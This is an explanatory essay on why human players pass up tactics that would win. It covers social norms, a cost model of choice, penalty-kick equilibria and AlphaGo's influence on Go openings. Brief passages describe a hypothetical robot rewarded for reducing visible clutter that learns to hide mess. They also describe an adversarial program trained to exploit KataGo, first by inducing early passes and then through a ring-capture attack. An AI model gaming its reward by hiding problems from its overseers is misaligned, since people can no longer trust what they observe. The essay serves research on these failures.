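# Why human players avoid game tactics that would win

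## Games, winning tactics and reward signals

A game has rules and a way to decide who wins. Serious players mostly use whatever wins, yet many games, including some that millions of people have played for decades, have tactics that would win more often but that hardly anyone uses.

A program that learns a game with winning as its only goal often plays in ways that strong human players don't. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how one move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 looked to Go players like an operator's mistake. *Domain-Level Explainability* (2020) quotes a top player of the team video game Dota 2 after a loss to OpenAI's program OpenAI Five. The player's reaction to one of the bot's plays was "why aren't we doing that?"

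Human players sometimes avoid a winning tactic because they are following a shared norm about how the game should be played, which nobody gave to the program. In the Ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The optimal play is to accept any positive offer, but *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) points out that people behave quite differently because of fairness and ego. The Dota player's question, though, seems to come from someone who had never thought of the play or had misjudged it, since people seldom ask why they aren't doing something that everyone around them disapproves of. A person can also pass up a winning tactic because it is exhausting or because teammates would laugh.

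### Rules, scores and what a program learns from

*Playing for More than the Win* (Epstein, 2022) defines a board game by its rules, which fix the starting position, the moves open to a player in every position, the positions that end play, and the outcome of each ending (win, loss or draw). Sports, card games and video games have the same parts but add hidden information, luck or physical skill.

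A tactic here means any way of playing that a player can choose, from a single move to a plan for the whole game. Epstein uses the word only for a sequence of moves that repeatedly threaten the opponent's pieces, and calls a longer build-up of advantage a strategy. The broader sense is more useful here because people avoid both. A winning tactic raises a given player's chance of winning against the opponents that player actually meets. The player matters because a tactic that depends on very deep calculation may win for a machine and lose for a person, and the opponents matter because a tactic that beats beginners may fail against a club's best members. Players avoid a tactic whenever they fail to use it, even if they never thought of it.

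In reinforcement learning, as Dharna and colleagues describe it, a program tries actions over and over and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. The program's designers choose this reward signal, which might be +1 for a win in chess or the points on the screen in an Atari game.

Many game programs improve through self-play, in which they play against copies of themselves. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 learned partly from games against itself. AlphaGo started with 30 million examples of expert play before it switched to self-play, while its successor AlphaZero, by Epstein's account, had no expert examples at all. A program that begins by copying experts may also learn to avoid the tactics that they avoid. According to *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a self-play agent for the online strategy game Generals.io came first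 in all ten weekly standings that overlapped with its deployment. It also beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67.

A reward signal can leave out things that people care about. Dharna and colleagues imagine a household robot whose designers want everything put where it belongs but reward it for reducing visible clutter. Mess in the wrong cabinet doesn't affect the reward, so the robot may learn to hide things. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) describes a similar gap in a video game, where a player can put a basket over a shopkeeper's head and then steal unnoticed. The game in effect penalizes theft only when it is seen. If a program is trained only on wins, an opponent's sneer or an evening of boredom doesn't affect its reward unless it changes who wins.

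### What makes something a norm

In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines norms by what people believe about one another. A rule is a social norm in a population when enough members know that it exists and applies to a certain type of situation, and prefer to follow it there on condition that they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough other people follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough other people expect them to follow it. For some people, the second belief must come with the prospect of punishment or reward. How many people count as "enough" varies with the norm and the person, and a norm can exist even if some people cheat.

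She reserves the term for situations in which people's interests conflict but everyone could also gain together. A games club is an example, because each member might win a little more by stalling, but everyone would have a worse evening if they all did it.

The idea that conformity is conditional has experimental support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes an Ultimatum experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez in which the proposer could split $10 evenly, keep $8 and offer $2, or let a coin pick between those two splits. Most participants believed that the others considered both the even split and the coin fair. Proposers chose the coin most often when responders knew about it and could see whether the proposer had used it. When responders could see the resulting split but not whether a coin had produced it, proposers most often kept $8. The two conditions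 had the same fairness standard and differed only in the chance of getting caught. This suggests that many people need the threat of a reaction, as well as others' expectations, to conform.

A taste has no such conditions. A player who finds a tactic ugly, and would avoid it even if the whole club took it up, is acting on taste. Bicchieri compares brushing her teeth, which she does whatever others do, with asking for a salary in proportion to her education, which she would not do if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. Taste and norm can even conflict. In a study from the early 1970s, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Similarly, every member of a club could be privately happy to see a tactic used while assuming that the rest object.

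Habit is harder to separate from norms, because people follow many norms without thinking. Bicchieri treats both as default rules that a familiar situation triggers. The difference is that a player who discovers that others have stopped following the rule will carry on if it was a habit, but no longer has a reason to conform if it was a norm.

Written rules are the simplest case because someone with authority sets them and attaches a formal penalty. Norms are informal, and their penalties, if any, range from gossip to ostracism. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, explains that conventions such as shaking hands require only that people expect others to follow them. People conform because they want to coordinate, and someone who deviates alone mostly hurts himself.

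Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood disagree with Bicchieri about what counts as a norm. On their account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents alongside hers, a significant proportion of the group must hold the relevant normative attitudes themselves, and a significant proportion must know this. The club whose members all privately like the tactic has a norm against it on Bicchieri's account but, it seems, not on theirs. The disagreement matters less here because on either account an observer has to find out what the members think. When people don't do something, Bicchieri writes, the absence may be "due to a proscription or to something else", and an observer can't tell which from behavior alone.

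### A model of the choice

A simple model shows where each reason enters. A player chooses from the considered set, the tactics that the player knows of and thinks about. This set can be small. Chess and Go masters report looking at far fewer moves than programs do, and Epstein remarks that an expert who calls a program's move "creative" is really admitting to never having seriously considered it. Habit shrinks the set further. The player then strikes out anything beyond his or her powers to carry out, and gives each remaining tactic a score:

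V·q − S − D − E − R

The player picks the tactic with the highest score. The letters stand for the following:

- V is the value of winning to this player.
- q is the chance of winning that the player believes the tactic gives, which may be wrong.
- S is social sanction, a cost that other people impose, such as ridicule, exclusion, retaliation or blame.
- D is distaste, the player's own dislike of playing that way.
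- E is effort, with boredom included.
- R is reluctance to break the spirit of the rules, meaning what the players take the rules to be for, beyond what the text says.

All the terms are in the same unit. If V is 100, one point is worth one percentage point of winning chance, so an S of 8 means the player would give up eight percentage points to avoid the ridicule.

Some players will refuse a tactic however much is at stake. For them, R is an absolute bar that removes the tactic before any scoring starts, rather than a penalty that a large enough gain could outweigh. Bicchieri describes norms against gratuitous harm this way, since most people don't even consider hurting somebody for no reason. Such a bar would be hard to tell from ignorance, because in both cases the tactic is missing from the considered set.

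Norms have no separate letter because they can work through S, when the player fears what others will do, or through R, when the player thinks others are entitled to expect restraint. R can also be a private conviction about what the game is for, which doesn't require a norm.

Nobody does this arithmetic during a game, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists good objections to treating conformity as a cost-benefit calculation. Some norms carry no sanctions, and people often conform when they are anonymous and have nothing to fear. A model with only S could not explain either fact, but keeping R separate partly addresses both objections. Bicchieri accepts such models as reconstructions of behavior if they make testable predictions, such as that behavior will change once sanctions are clearly absent.

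### One refusal, six explanations

In an invented board game, a club player values a win at 100 points. The player usually attacks, which wins 50% of games, for a score of 50. Another tactic, walling, is to close the position, shuffle the pieces back and forth, and wait for the opponent to overreach. Walling seems to win 56% of games, a gain of 6 points, but the player never uses it. The table shows six versions of this story, and any deduction from these scores is zero unless the table gives it a value.

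| Why the player declines | Score of walling | Score of attacking | Program trained only on wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared opponents know how to break the wall, and it wins only 47% against them | 47 | 50 | Rejects walling |
| The player has never thought of walling, or believes that it wins 45% | None, or 45 | 50 | Can adopt it |
| Other members mock anyone who walls (S = 8) | 56 − 8 = 48 | 50 | Can adopt it |
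| The player finds walling ugly (D = 8) | 56 − 8 = 48 | 50 | Can adopt it |
| Walling means four tedious hours a game (E = 8) | 56 − 8 = 48 | 50 | Can adopt it |
| The player thinks that the game is meant to be a fight (R = 8) | 56 − 8 = 48 | 50 | Can adopt it |

From across the room, all six look the same. The player attacks, game after game.

Drawbacks totaling more than 6 points are enough to stop a player from walling, and they can come from several sources. A player who feels a little mockery, distaste, tedium and reluctance, at 2 points each, also ends up at 48 and would struggle to name the reason. If winning were worth 150 points, walling's extra 6% would be worth 9, which outweighs drawbacks of 8, and the player would start to wall despite the mockery or tedium. Higher stakes would not change the choice of a player who has never thought of walling, or one for whom R is an absolute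 bar.

The table's entries for the program follow from what its reward signal measures. Where walling fails against prepared opponents, self-play is likely to expose the weakness, because the program's copies can learn to break the wall as the club members did. In the other five versions, walling wins 56% of games, and the reward signal reflects nothing else about it. The program gets no penalty for a four-hour game, and nobody at the club can embarrass it. Only two of those five explanations, the mockery and the reluctance, could involve a norm, though an observer who sees the program wall and the player attack might conclude that the player is obeying one.

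The table uses "can adopt" because training on wins doesn't guarantee that a program will find every winning tactic. The example also assumes that walling works as well for the player as for the program, which someone would have to check in a real game. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play, which beats people or other strong opponents, from perfect play, which means making an optimal move in every legal position, as judged by an exact solver. It studies the gap between the two in Connect Four and Chomp, where such a solver is available. A program can win often without playing perfectly, so a program that never walls is weak evidence that walling loses.

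## Tactics that only appear to win

Players sometimes avoid a tactic because it would lower their own chance of winning, and avoiding it is then good play. In the model, the player's low q is correct, and S, D, E and R can all be zero.

Onlookers can miss this because a losing tactic may have an excellent record. That can happen in four ways.

Opponents may learn to counter a tactic, as some did with walling in the invented board game. Someone who had only seen walling used against newcomers would overrate it. David Sirlin, who wrote *Playing to Win*, suspects this is true of most tactics that players call unbeatable.

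A tactic may also work only while it is rare. Opponents may already know the counter but not bother with it while the tactic is uncommon, because using it leaves them open to something else. In poker, for example, anyone can call a bluff, but a player who calls every bet loses a lot of money to strong hands. A player can therefore get away with bluffing now and then, but not with bluffing every hand.

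A player may not be able to carry out a tactic well enough for it to win. *Stop Guessing* (Bransen, Janssen and Davis, 2025) simulated soccer goalkeepers facing penalty kicks. A keeper who dives early has to guess the direction but can reach farther, while one who dives late can read the kicker's movements but has less time to reach the ball. One keeper with a modest reach who read kickers well saved 19.4% of on-target kicks during games by diving late, compared with 15.3% by diving early. Another couldn't dive late at all and did best by diving early, saving 18.6%. A machine with faster or more exact control could have still other winning tactics.

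Finally, the onlooker may be measuring the wrong thing. Suppose a flashy tactic in a card game wins by 10 points in 40% of games and loses by 2 points in the rest, while a dull one wins by 1 point in 55% of games and loses by 1 point in the rest. The flashy tactic averages 2.8 points a game and the dull one 0.1, so a program rewarded for points would learn the flashy tactic, even though the dull one wins more games.

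Players can make the same mistake with matches and tournaments. Suppose a team needs only a draw to reach the next round, and all-out attack wins 50% of such matches and draws 10%, while sitting back wins 30% and draws 50%. Attacking wins more often, but sitting back takes the team through 80% of the time instead of 60%.

### An invented penalty kick

Penalty kicks are good for studying tactics that work only while they are rare, because each player has few choices and the result is clear within a second. The kicker shoots from 11 meters with only the goalkeeper in the way. In a simplified version, the kicker aims at a side or at the center, and the keeper dives or stays put. They choose at the same moment. The table below gives invented numbers for the kicker's chance of scoring.

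| | Keeper dives | Keeper stays |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to a side | 70% | 95% |
| Kick to the center | 90% | 30% |

Neither the kicker nor the keeper can safely make the same choice every time. If kickers always shot to a side, keepers would always dive, leaving the center open. The stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which each player mixes the two choices in proportions that leave the other with nothing to gain by switching.

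To find the keeper's mix, let d be the share of kicks on which the keeper dives. The kicker's chances of scoring are:

Side: 0.70d + 0.95(1 − d) = 0.95 − 0.25d

Center: 0.90d + 0.30(1 − d) = 0.30 + 0.60d

The kicker has no reason to prefer either kick when both are equally likely to score, which gives 0.65 = 0.85d, so d is about 0.76. Both kicks then score about 76% of the time.

The kicker's mix comes from the keeper's side of the problem. Let s be the share of kicks that go to a side. The chance of conceding a goal is:

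Dive: 0.70s + 0.90(1 − s) = 0.90 − 0.20s

Stay: 0.95s + 0.30(1 − s) = 0.30 + 0.65s

These are equal when 0.60 = 0.85s, so s is about 0.71. In equilibrium, kickers kick to a side 71% of the time and to the center 29%.

If keepers dived too often, 85% of the time instead of 76%, kicks to the center would score 81% of the time and kicks to the side 74%. A kicker who switched the next kick from a side to the center would raise the chance of scoring by seven percentage points, and anyone with the records could correctly report that kickers underuse the center.

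Kickers shouldn't always aim for the centre, because keepers would notice and adjust. The next table shows the results for different shares of central kicks once keepers have found their best reply.

| Share of kicks to the center | Keeper's best reply | Central kicks that score | Side kicks that score | All kicks that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Dive | None taken | 70% | 70% |
| 15% | Dive | 90% | 70% | 73% |
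| 29% | Dive 76% of the time | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 50% | Stay | 30% | 95% | 62.5% |
| 100% | Stay | 30% | None taken | 30% |

When 15% of penalty kicks go to the center, a central kick is 20 percentage points more likely to score than a side kick. That advantage applies to one more central kick while keepers are still diving, and it disappears when the share of central kicks reaches 29%. If every kick went to the center, keepers would stand still and kickers would score 30% of the time, far less often than if they never aimed there.

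### What real kickers do

In *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous*, Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) tested a game of this kind on 459 penalties from the French and Italian first divisions. In their model, as summarized in Azar and Bar-Eli's *Do soccer players play the mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium?* (2009), each player could choose left, center or right, and a keeper who stayed in the center always stopped a central kick. From assumptions like these, Chiappori and his colleagues predicted which choices would be more common than others if players were in equilibrium. The data matched their predictions, including that kickers would choose their left more often than their right.

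Levitt returned to penalty kicks in a popular book, *Think Like a Freak* (Levitt and Dubner, 2014), which reports that keepers jump to the kicker's left 57% of the time, jump to the right 41% of the time, and stay put 2% of the time. Only 17% of kicks go to the center, yet these are seven percentage points more likely to succeed than kicks to a corner. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organization that applies behavioral research, presented this seven-point difference as advice for Steven Gerrard's team. Levitt and Dubner concede that keepers would adapt if kickers went to the center more often.

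The seven-point gap is also uncertain. If it comes from the same 459 kicks, only about 78 of them (17%) were central. The gap would then have a standard error of about five points, so luck could easily account for it.

Azar and Bar-Eli collected 286 penalties from television archives and had three independent judges record where each kick went and what the keeper did. They then calculated the equilibrium from the scoring rates. Kickers shot to the center 28.7% of the time, against a predicted 20.3%, and keepers stayed there 6.3% of the time, against a predicted 11.0%. The equilibrium still fit the data much better than the alternatives they tried, such as players choosing at random with equal probabilities.

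In the sample, 71 of 82 central kicks scored (87%), as did 173 of 204 side kicks (85%). Every side kick scored when the keeper went elsewhere, which suggests that the sample leaves out shots that missed the goal. Shots at a corner are probably more likely to go wide, so the true gap may be somewhat larger.

Two of the larger studies of penalty kicks can't show whether kickers neglect the center, because the main game in both has only two choices, left and right. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found in 2003 that players were close to equilibrium in 1,417 penalties, and Tuyls and colleagues revisited his work with 12,399 penalties in *Game Plan* (2020).

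Bransen and colleagues had data on when players made up their minds in 7,872 penalties, which the judges in the 286-kick study didn't record. An expert noted whether each kicker had picked a spot in advance or waited to see where the keeper was going and, for about half the kicks, whether the keeper dived early or late. Kickers who had decided on the center in advance scored about 85% of the time against keepers who dived early, but only 27% against keepers who waited.

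Keepers waited on 38.5% of kicks. If their timing didn't depend on the kick, these rates imply that a central kick chosen in advance scores about 63% of the time, compared with 76% for a kick chosen in advance to the kicker's natural corner (the left for a right-footed player). Kickers chose the center in advance 11.5% of the time, though they never should in the equilibrium that Bransen and colleagues computed.

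That seems to contradict the seven-point advantage, but the two results may be about different tactics. A kicker who watches the keeper can still shoot at the center after the keeper has left it. Kickers who waited scored 77% against late divers and 85% against early ones. If a dataset combines their central kicks with central kicks chosen in advance, the center can look like a good target even when choosing it in advance is a mistake.

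Waiting for the keeper is hard, though, because it leaves little time to adjust the kick. Bransen and colleagues warn that the scoring rates may partly reflect which players are able to use each tactic. A central kick chosen in advance is still a good idea against a keeper who always dives early. One player who had worked this out, quoted in The Week's *On the spot*, told the BBC that she had watched the opposing goalkeeper dive "quite early" on every penalty.

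Central kicks have done better in shoot-outs at big tournaments. The Conversation's *Aim for the middle* describes 440 shoot-out kicks at World Cups and European Championships from 1976 to 2016. Keepers stayed in the center 3% of the time, and central kicks succeeded considerably more often than others. Partway through the 2022 World Cup, Fox Sports' *Penalty takers are finding success down the middle at World Cup 2022* (2022) counted seven central kicks among 33 in shoot-outs, and all seven scored.

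Seven kicks is a very small sample. A kick that scores three times in four would produce a run of seven goals about 13% of the time. The height of a kick to the center also matters. The Week reports an analysis of 292 World Cup shoot-out kicks from 1982 to 2022 in which the center at medium height was the worst choice.

### Fear of looking foolish

Levitt and Dubner think kickers avoid the center partly out of "the fear of shame." A kicker who shoots straight at a keeper who hasn't moved looks pathetic, while one whose shot to the corner is stopped by a good save has at least made an honest attempt. Critics say something similar about American football coaches who kick the ball away on fourth down. Levitt and Dubner add that no player would admit to this fear, which makes their explanation hard to check by asking players.

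Palacios-Huerta disagrees. He said in an interview, which Goldenberg (2006) passed on to the website Boing Boing, that one could just as well argue that scoring down the middle is a great honor and having the shot stopped is no great embarrassment. His example was Antonín Panenka, who won the 1976 European final for Czechoslovakia with a soft kick to the middle and became so famous for it that the kick is named after him.

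Neither side measured how much shame or honor kickers feel, but the invented penalty game shows what to look for in the data. Suppose a kicker minds having a central shot stopped by a standing keeper as much as losing an extra half a goal. The center is now less attractive, but kickers still go there 29% of the time in the new equilibrium. If they went there less often, keepers would do best to dive every time, which would make the central kick very safe and tempt kickers back. At the new equilibrium, keepers dive 83% of the time, and central kicks score 80% of the time, compared with 74% for side kicks.

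So if keepers respond well, shame doesn't change the number of central kicks but raises their success rate. The low share of kicks that go to the center, 17%, is therefore poor evidence of shame. A gap in success rates would be better evidence, but the gap was seven points with a large margin of error in one dataset and about two points in another. In the data from Bransen and colleagues, central kicks chosen in advance seem to do worse than kicks to the natural corner. Shame may affect some kickers in some shoot-outs, but it isn't needed to explain these numbers.

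There is better evidence of such a feeling among goalkeepers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Goalkeeping with an ancient mind* describes interviews in which keepers told Azar that they feel worse about conceding a goal after standing still than after diving. It also reports that keepers stopped 33.3% of kicks when they stayed put, 14.2% when they jumped left and 12.6% when they jumped right.

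The 33.3% save rate for staying put comes from only 18 of the same 286 kicks. Ten of those 18 happened to go to the center, compared with 28.7% of the whole sample. With the whole sample's mix of kick directions, staying put would stop about 17% of kicks, compared with 12% for diving left and 11% for diving right. Even the 17% depends on how keepers did against those ten central kicks. Standing still was probably better than diving, but by much less than in the raw figures.

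A keeper's dislike of standing still would also help explain why kickers in that sample shot at the center more often than the equilibrium predicted. Kickers can shoot there more often before such a keeper decides to stay in the middle.

### Evidence that a tactic would survive

A tactic's average success rate combines results against opponents who were ready for it and opponents who weren't. Its success rate against opponents who expect it and know the best reply is more useful. For a central kick chosen in advance, that rate is roughly the 27% against keepers who wait, which is too low to justify using the kick regularly.

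Often no such number exists, because hardly anyone has used the tactic enough for opponents to prepare. The next best evidence is how its success rate changes as it becomes more common. Keepers may have learned to counter the stutter step, in which the kicker slows or stops during the run-up to make the keeper move first. VCoaching's *Should penalty takers stop their run up* (2026) cites a count by the French newspaper *L'Équipe* of the first 60 penalties at the 2026 World Cup. Kickers scored 53% of the 19 they took with a stutter or pause and 70% of the rest.

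FOX 29's *World Cup penalty takers keep gambling on the stutter step* reports a total of 39 goals from 60 penalties, which fits 10 goals from 19 with a stutter and 29 from 41 without. Three more goals from stuttered kicks would have almost closed the gap. Weaker kickers may also have been more likely to stutter. To show that keepers have learned to counter the stutter, someone would need to follow the same kickers over several seasons and find that they scored less often as keepers got used to them.

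Repeated games between the same opponents help show whether a tactic is sound or only surprising. In *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, Sentana (2025) had junior players face the same opponents repeatedly in penalty kicks and found results consistent with equilibrium play. If even juniors respond to each other this well, a tactic that keeps working against a familiar opponent is better supported than one that surprises a stranger. Tournaments can also test tactics this way if the players are well known and their past games are public. So can self-play, although a program's copies may miss an existing counter.

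The evidence also has to come from players of similar ability who are trying to win the same thing. Kicking a penalty down the middle may work for a player who can watch the keeper during the run-up but be a poor choice for a teammate who can't.

What counts as surviving depends on the tactic. A tactic with an easy counter will do worse than the alternatives once opponents learn the counter, and it won't recover. A tactic that depends on being rare should lose its advantage as more people use it, until it does about as well as the alternatives. Good players will still use it some of the time.

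## Winning tactics that players have not found or have misjudged

A tactic can work even against prepared opponents and still go unused because players don't know that it wins. Some have never thought of it. Others know the tactic but underrate it, often because they read or were taught that it was bad.

Players who have missed or misjudged a winning tactic can look as if they are obeying a norm against it. A Go teacher who tells a pupil "we don't play there" is usually giving advice about how to win. The pupil would drop this advice on learning that the move wins more games, whereas someone following a norm has a reason to avoid a move even when everyone knows it is strong.

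### Moves that never come to mind

When a familiar solution comes to mind, people often fail to see a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, and Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet measured it in chess masters in 2008. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) cites that work as evidence that even experts pass over unfamiliar options that are objectively better. A master may have the skill to work out the better move but never start analysing it.

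Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, give an example from AlphaZero's chess. White has been playing on the kingside, the half of the board where the kings start, and most players would continue there by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to the back row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, which was the only plan that kept White's advantage. Schut and colleagues suspect that people form fixed ideas about which plans suit which positions, and that AlphaZero, which learned by self-play, never picked up those ideas.

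They then tried to teach people concepts that AlphaZero had learned. AlphaZero's neural network turns a position into a long list of numbers, and they defined a concept as a direction in the space of those numbers. To find each concept, they looked for the simplest direction that fitted a stretch of AlphaZero's play. They kept the concept only if it helped another program that lacked it and contained something found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

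Four of the world's top grandmasters tried puzzles built from these concepts and then studied AlphaZero's answers. Afterward, all four were better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. The sample was small, and agreeing with AlphaZero on puzzles isn't the same as winning more games. But if the players did learn these ideas from a few examples, they hadn't missed them because of a fixed capability limit. A chess norm against moves such as putting a queen on the back row also seems unlikely.

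People can also keep using a strategy they learned from machines after the machines are gone. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, describe an experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues in which only one person in 600 discovered a counterintuitive strategy alone. When the experimenters put three learning programs into the first generation of participants, the strategy spread and lasted through four more all-human generations. If participants had disliked or disapproved of the strategy, they would probably have let it die out.

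### The attack on KataGo

Some tactics are easy to carry out but very hard to find. In 2022 an amateur Go player, Kellin Pelrine, beat KataGo, a program stronger than the version of AlphaGo that defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones, removing it from the board, by filling every empty point next to it. Pelrine's tactic was to let KataGo build a ring-shaped group and then slowly surround it. KataGo rates such groups as almost impossible to capture until it is too late to save them.

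Pelrine learned this from another program, an adversary that he and his colleagues had trained solely to beat KataGo (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, 2023). KataGo didn't learn from the training games, and the adversary could look up the moves KataGo was likely to make. The adversary started against weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one each time it was winning consistently.

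The adversary first learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules that computers use. Human players would have scored the same position as an easy win for KataGo. After the researchers blocked this trick and resumed training, the adversary found the ring attack. With it, the adversary won every game against a version of KataGo about as strong as a top European professional, 96% of games against a superhuman version, and 72% against a still stronger one that simulated 10 million moves before each of its own.

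Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then repeatedly beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another superhuman program, without help. Other Go enthusiasts have since used the attack on other programs. As of July 2023, attempts to fix the weakness, including some by KataGo's lead developer, had failed.

Amateurs could have used the ring attack for years if they had known about it. They had little chance to discover it, because the positions it needs rarely come up in games between people. It also doesn't win at a Go club if the members can see that a ring is in danger. KataGo didn't find it in self-play either, presumably because both copies overrated rings, so neither learned to attack them.

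### The early 3-3 invasion

The best-known example of a tactic that players knew but underrated also comes from Go. Players often open with a stone on a star point, which is on the fourth line from both edges of a corner. The opponent can invade at the 3-3 point, one step diagonally closer to the corner. The invader gets the corner, while the other player gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. The wall doesn't surround any territory yet, but it helps in later fights, an advantage Go players call influence.

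The textbook objection was that an early invasion gives away too much influence in exchange for one small corner. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) reports that players had long dismissed the standard sequence as unsuitable for the opening. *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* (Lin, 2017) says that other players would have ridiculed anyone who invaded behind a lone star stone. Players accepted the invasion only when the usual approaches from outside were bad.

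AlphaGo left out the last four moves of the textbook sequence, in which the invader made two moves to secure the corner and the opponent answered each by strengthening the wall. Without them, the corner is slightly less safe, but the wall is weaker and the invader can still secure the corner later. Lin calls the omission a blind spot in Go theory, since everyone who had learned the sequence would have played its last moves automatically.

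So the professionals may have been right to think poorly of the version of the invasion they knew. Lin writes that players still consider the wall from the old sequence far more valuable than the corner. The professionals had judged the invasion by a poor way of playing it and had never considered the better way.

AGA E-Journal's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 3* (2017) quotes counts by the professional Michael Redmond. AlphaGo invaded early in only two of the 60 online games that it played under the name Master, which was still enough to shock professionals. In a later series of 50 games against itself, it invaded early about 40 times. (That doesn't mean 40 of the 50 games, since one game alone had three invasions.)

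Professionals copied the invasion within months. Baker and Fan wrote in April 2017 that at least one had tried it in an official game. Later that month, Li Zhe invaded on the seventh move of a game, and in May the world champion Ke Jie did so on the sixth. By then, Lin reports, Ke Jie was using the invasion in almost every official game and had built a winning streak. The streak ended in a game where he didn't invade, but a handful of games is too few to tell how much the invasion affected his results.

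Li Zhe argued that the invasion takes away the room the star stone needs to make a secure group, so the wall can become a target instead of an asset.

The ridicule that Lin mentions did not deter professionals for long. Only beginners used to invade this way, and others mocked the move because they thought it was a mistake. Once Ke Jie was winning with it, they no longer had that reason to mock it.

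### Other inherited judgments

AlphaGo's Move 37, from its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, went against a similar teaching. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone to press it toward the edge. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver of DeepMind recalls that Go players learn from a young age to play this move only on the third or fourth line. AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Silver adds that players now consider the idea reasonable, which they probably wouldn't if the old rule had been about proper conduct.

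A Go proverb warns that there is only defeat on the second line, where stones gain little territory and leave the opponent with influence. Baker and Fan describe a game in which AlphaGo placed six stones there for only four points, in order to keep White's groups apart, and later gained a winning advantage. They write that most players would reject this sequence instantly because they couldn't bear "the ignominy" of playing it. Such a player may expect to lose, fear looking foolish, or both, and the quick rejection gives an observer little evidence of which.

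Doctrine can also come from one respected person. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an opening move that became popular in the late 1980s and early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the 20th century, called it poor, and it vanished from professional play soon afterward. He may well have been right, but players who gave the move up on his word also stopped playing the games that could have shown he was wrong.

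Poker professionals seem to have undervalued overbets, which are bets larger than the pot. The program Libratus used them aggressively when it beat champion players in 2017, although Dharna and colleagues say they weren't part of top-level play at the time. Professionals knew that the rules allowed overbets, so they had more likely misjudged them than never thought of them. They may also have been less able to use them well, because a player who overbets has to mix strong hands and bluffs in the right proportions, which a program can do more exactly than a person.

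### What 5.8 million moves show

Shin and colleagues tried to measure how much professional Go players as a group were missing, which famous moves can't show. They used 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, including only the first 60 moves of each game.

To rate a move, they had KataGo choose a move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after each. The move's quality is 100% minus the difference between the two estimates. If KataGo's choice gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player's move scores 97%. To measure a game's novelty, they found the first move that made it different from every earlier game in the database and subtracted that move's number from 60. If that was move 10, the game scores 50.

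The quality of play hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. Novelty had been slowly declining, because each new game adds to the stock of known sequences and makes it harder to be original early in a game. After 2016, novelty jumped too.

New moves also improved. Before superhuman programs arrived, the move that first departed from known sequences was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After they arrived, new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to 0.09. So for most of those 66 years, leaving the known sequences usually put a player at a slight disadvantage. The inherited openings were fairly good, and professionals had some reason to distrust experiments.

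Players might simply have memorized what the programs did, so Shin and colleagues checked for signs of that in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The rest still improved after 2016.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games have left every known sequence, which makes memorizing a reply practically impossible, yet moves 21 to 50 improved too.
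- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices. These also got better.
- They counted only those new moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Players were still leaving known sequences earlier.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, as if those games had come before 2016. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

So memorizing can't explain all of the improvement, although Shin and colleagues don't claim to have shown that novelty caused it. They measured the improvement with KataGo, which misjudges rings of stones and may give a high score to a move that works only for a player who can follow it up as well as KataGo can.

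An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), compared 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to early 2020 with the choices of Leela Zero. After AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, players could study its moves but not the reasoning behind them, and over the next 19 months they barely got closer to Leela Zero's standard. They improved markedly after October 2017, when Leela Zero became public and they could try any move, see how the program would answer, and see how much the move changed the chance of winning. Professionals who had no access to these programs because of military service did not improve.

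The 3-3 invasion caught on during those same 19 months. A professional can copy an invasion after seeing it once, but playing well afterward requires knowing how to handle unfamiliar responses. Lin points out that both players in one of Ke Jie's May 2017 games missed the right moment for an important move, and attributes this to their inexperience with the shape.

### How much changed

Beheim analyzed 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024. For each period, he compared how often players chose each pair of first moves with how often they had chosen it in the previous period. The difference spiked in 2018, then returned to its level before AlphaGo. The shift in the early 20th century had been much larger, and no new family of openings appeared after 2016. He calls the effect of AI "modest" and "short-lived," and Youngblood and colleagues cite his result to warn against treating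 a burst of novelty as lasting change.

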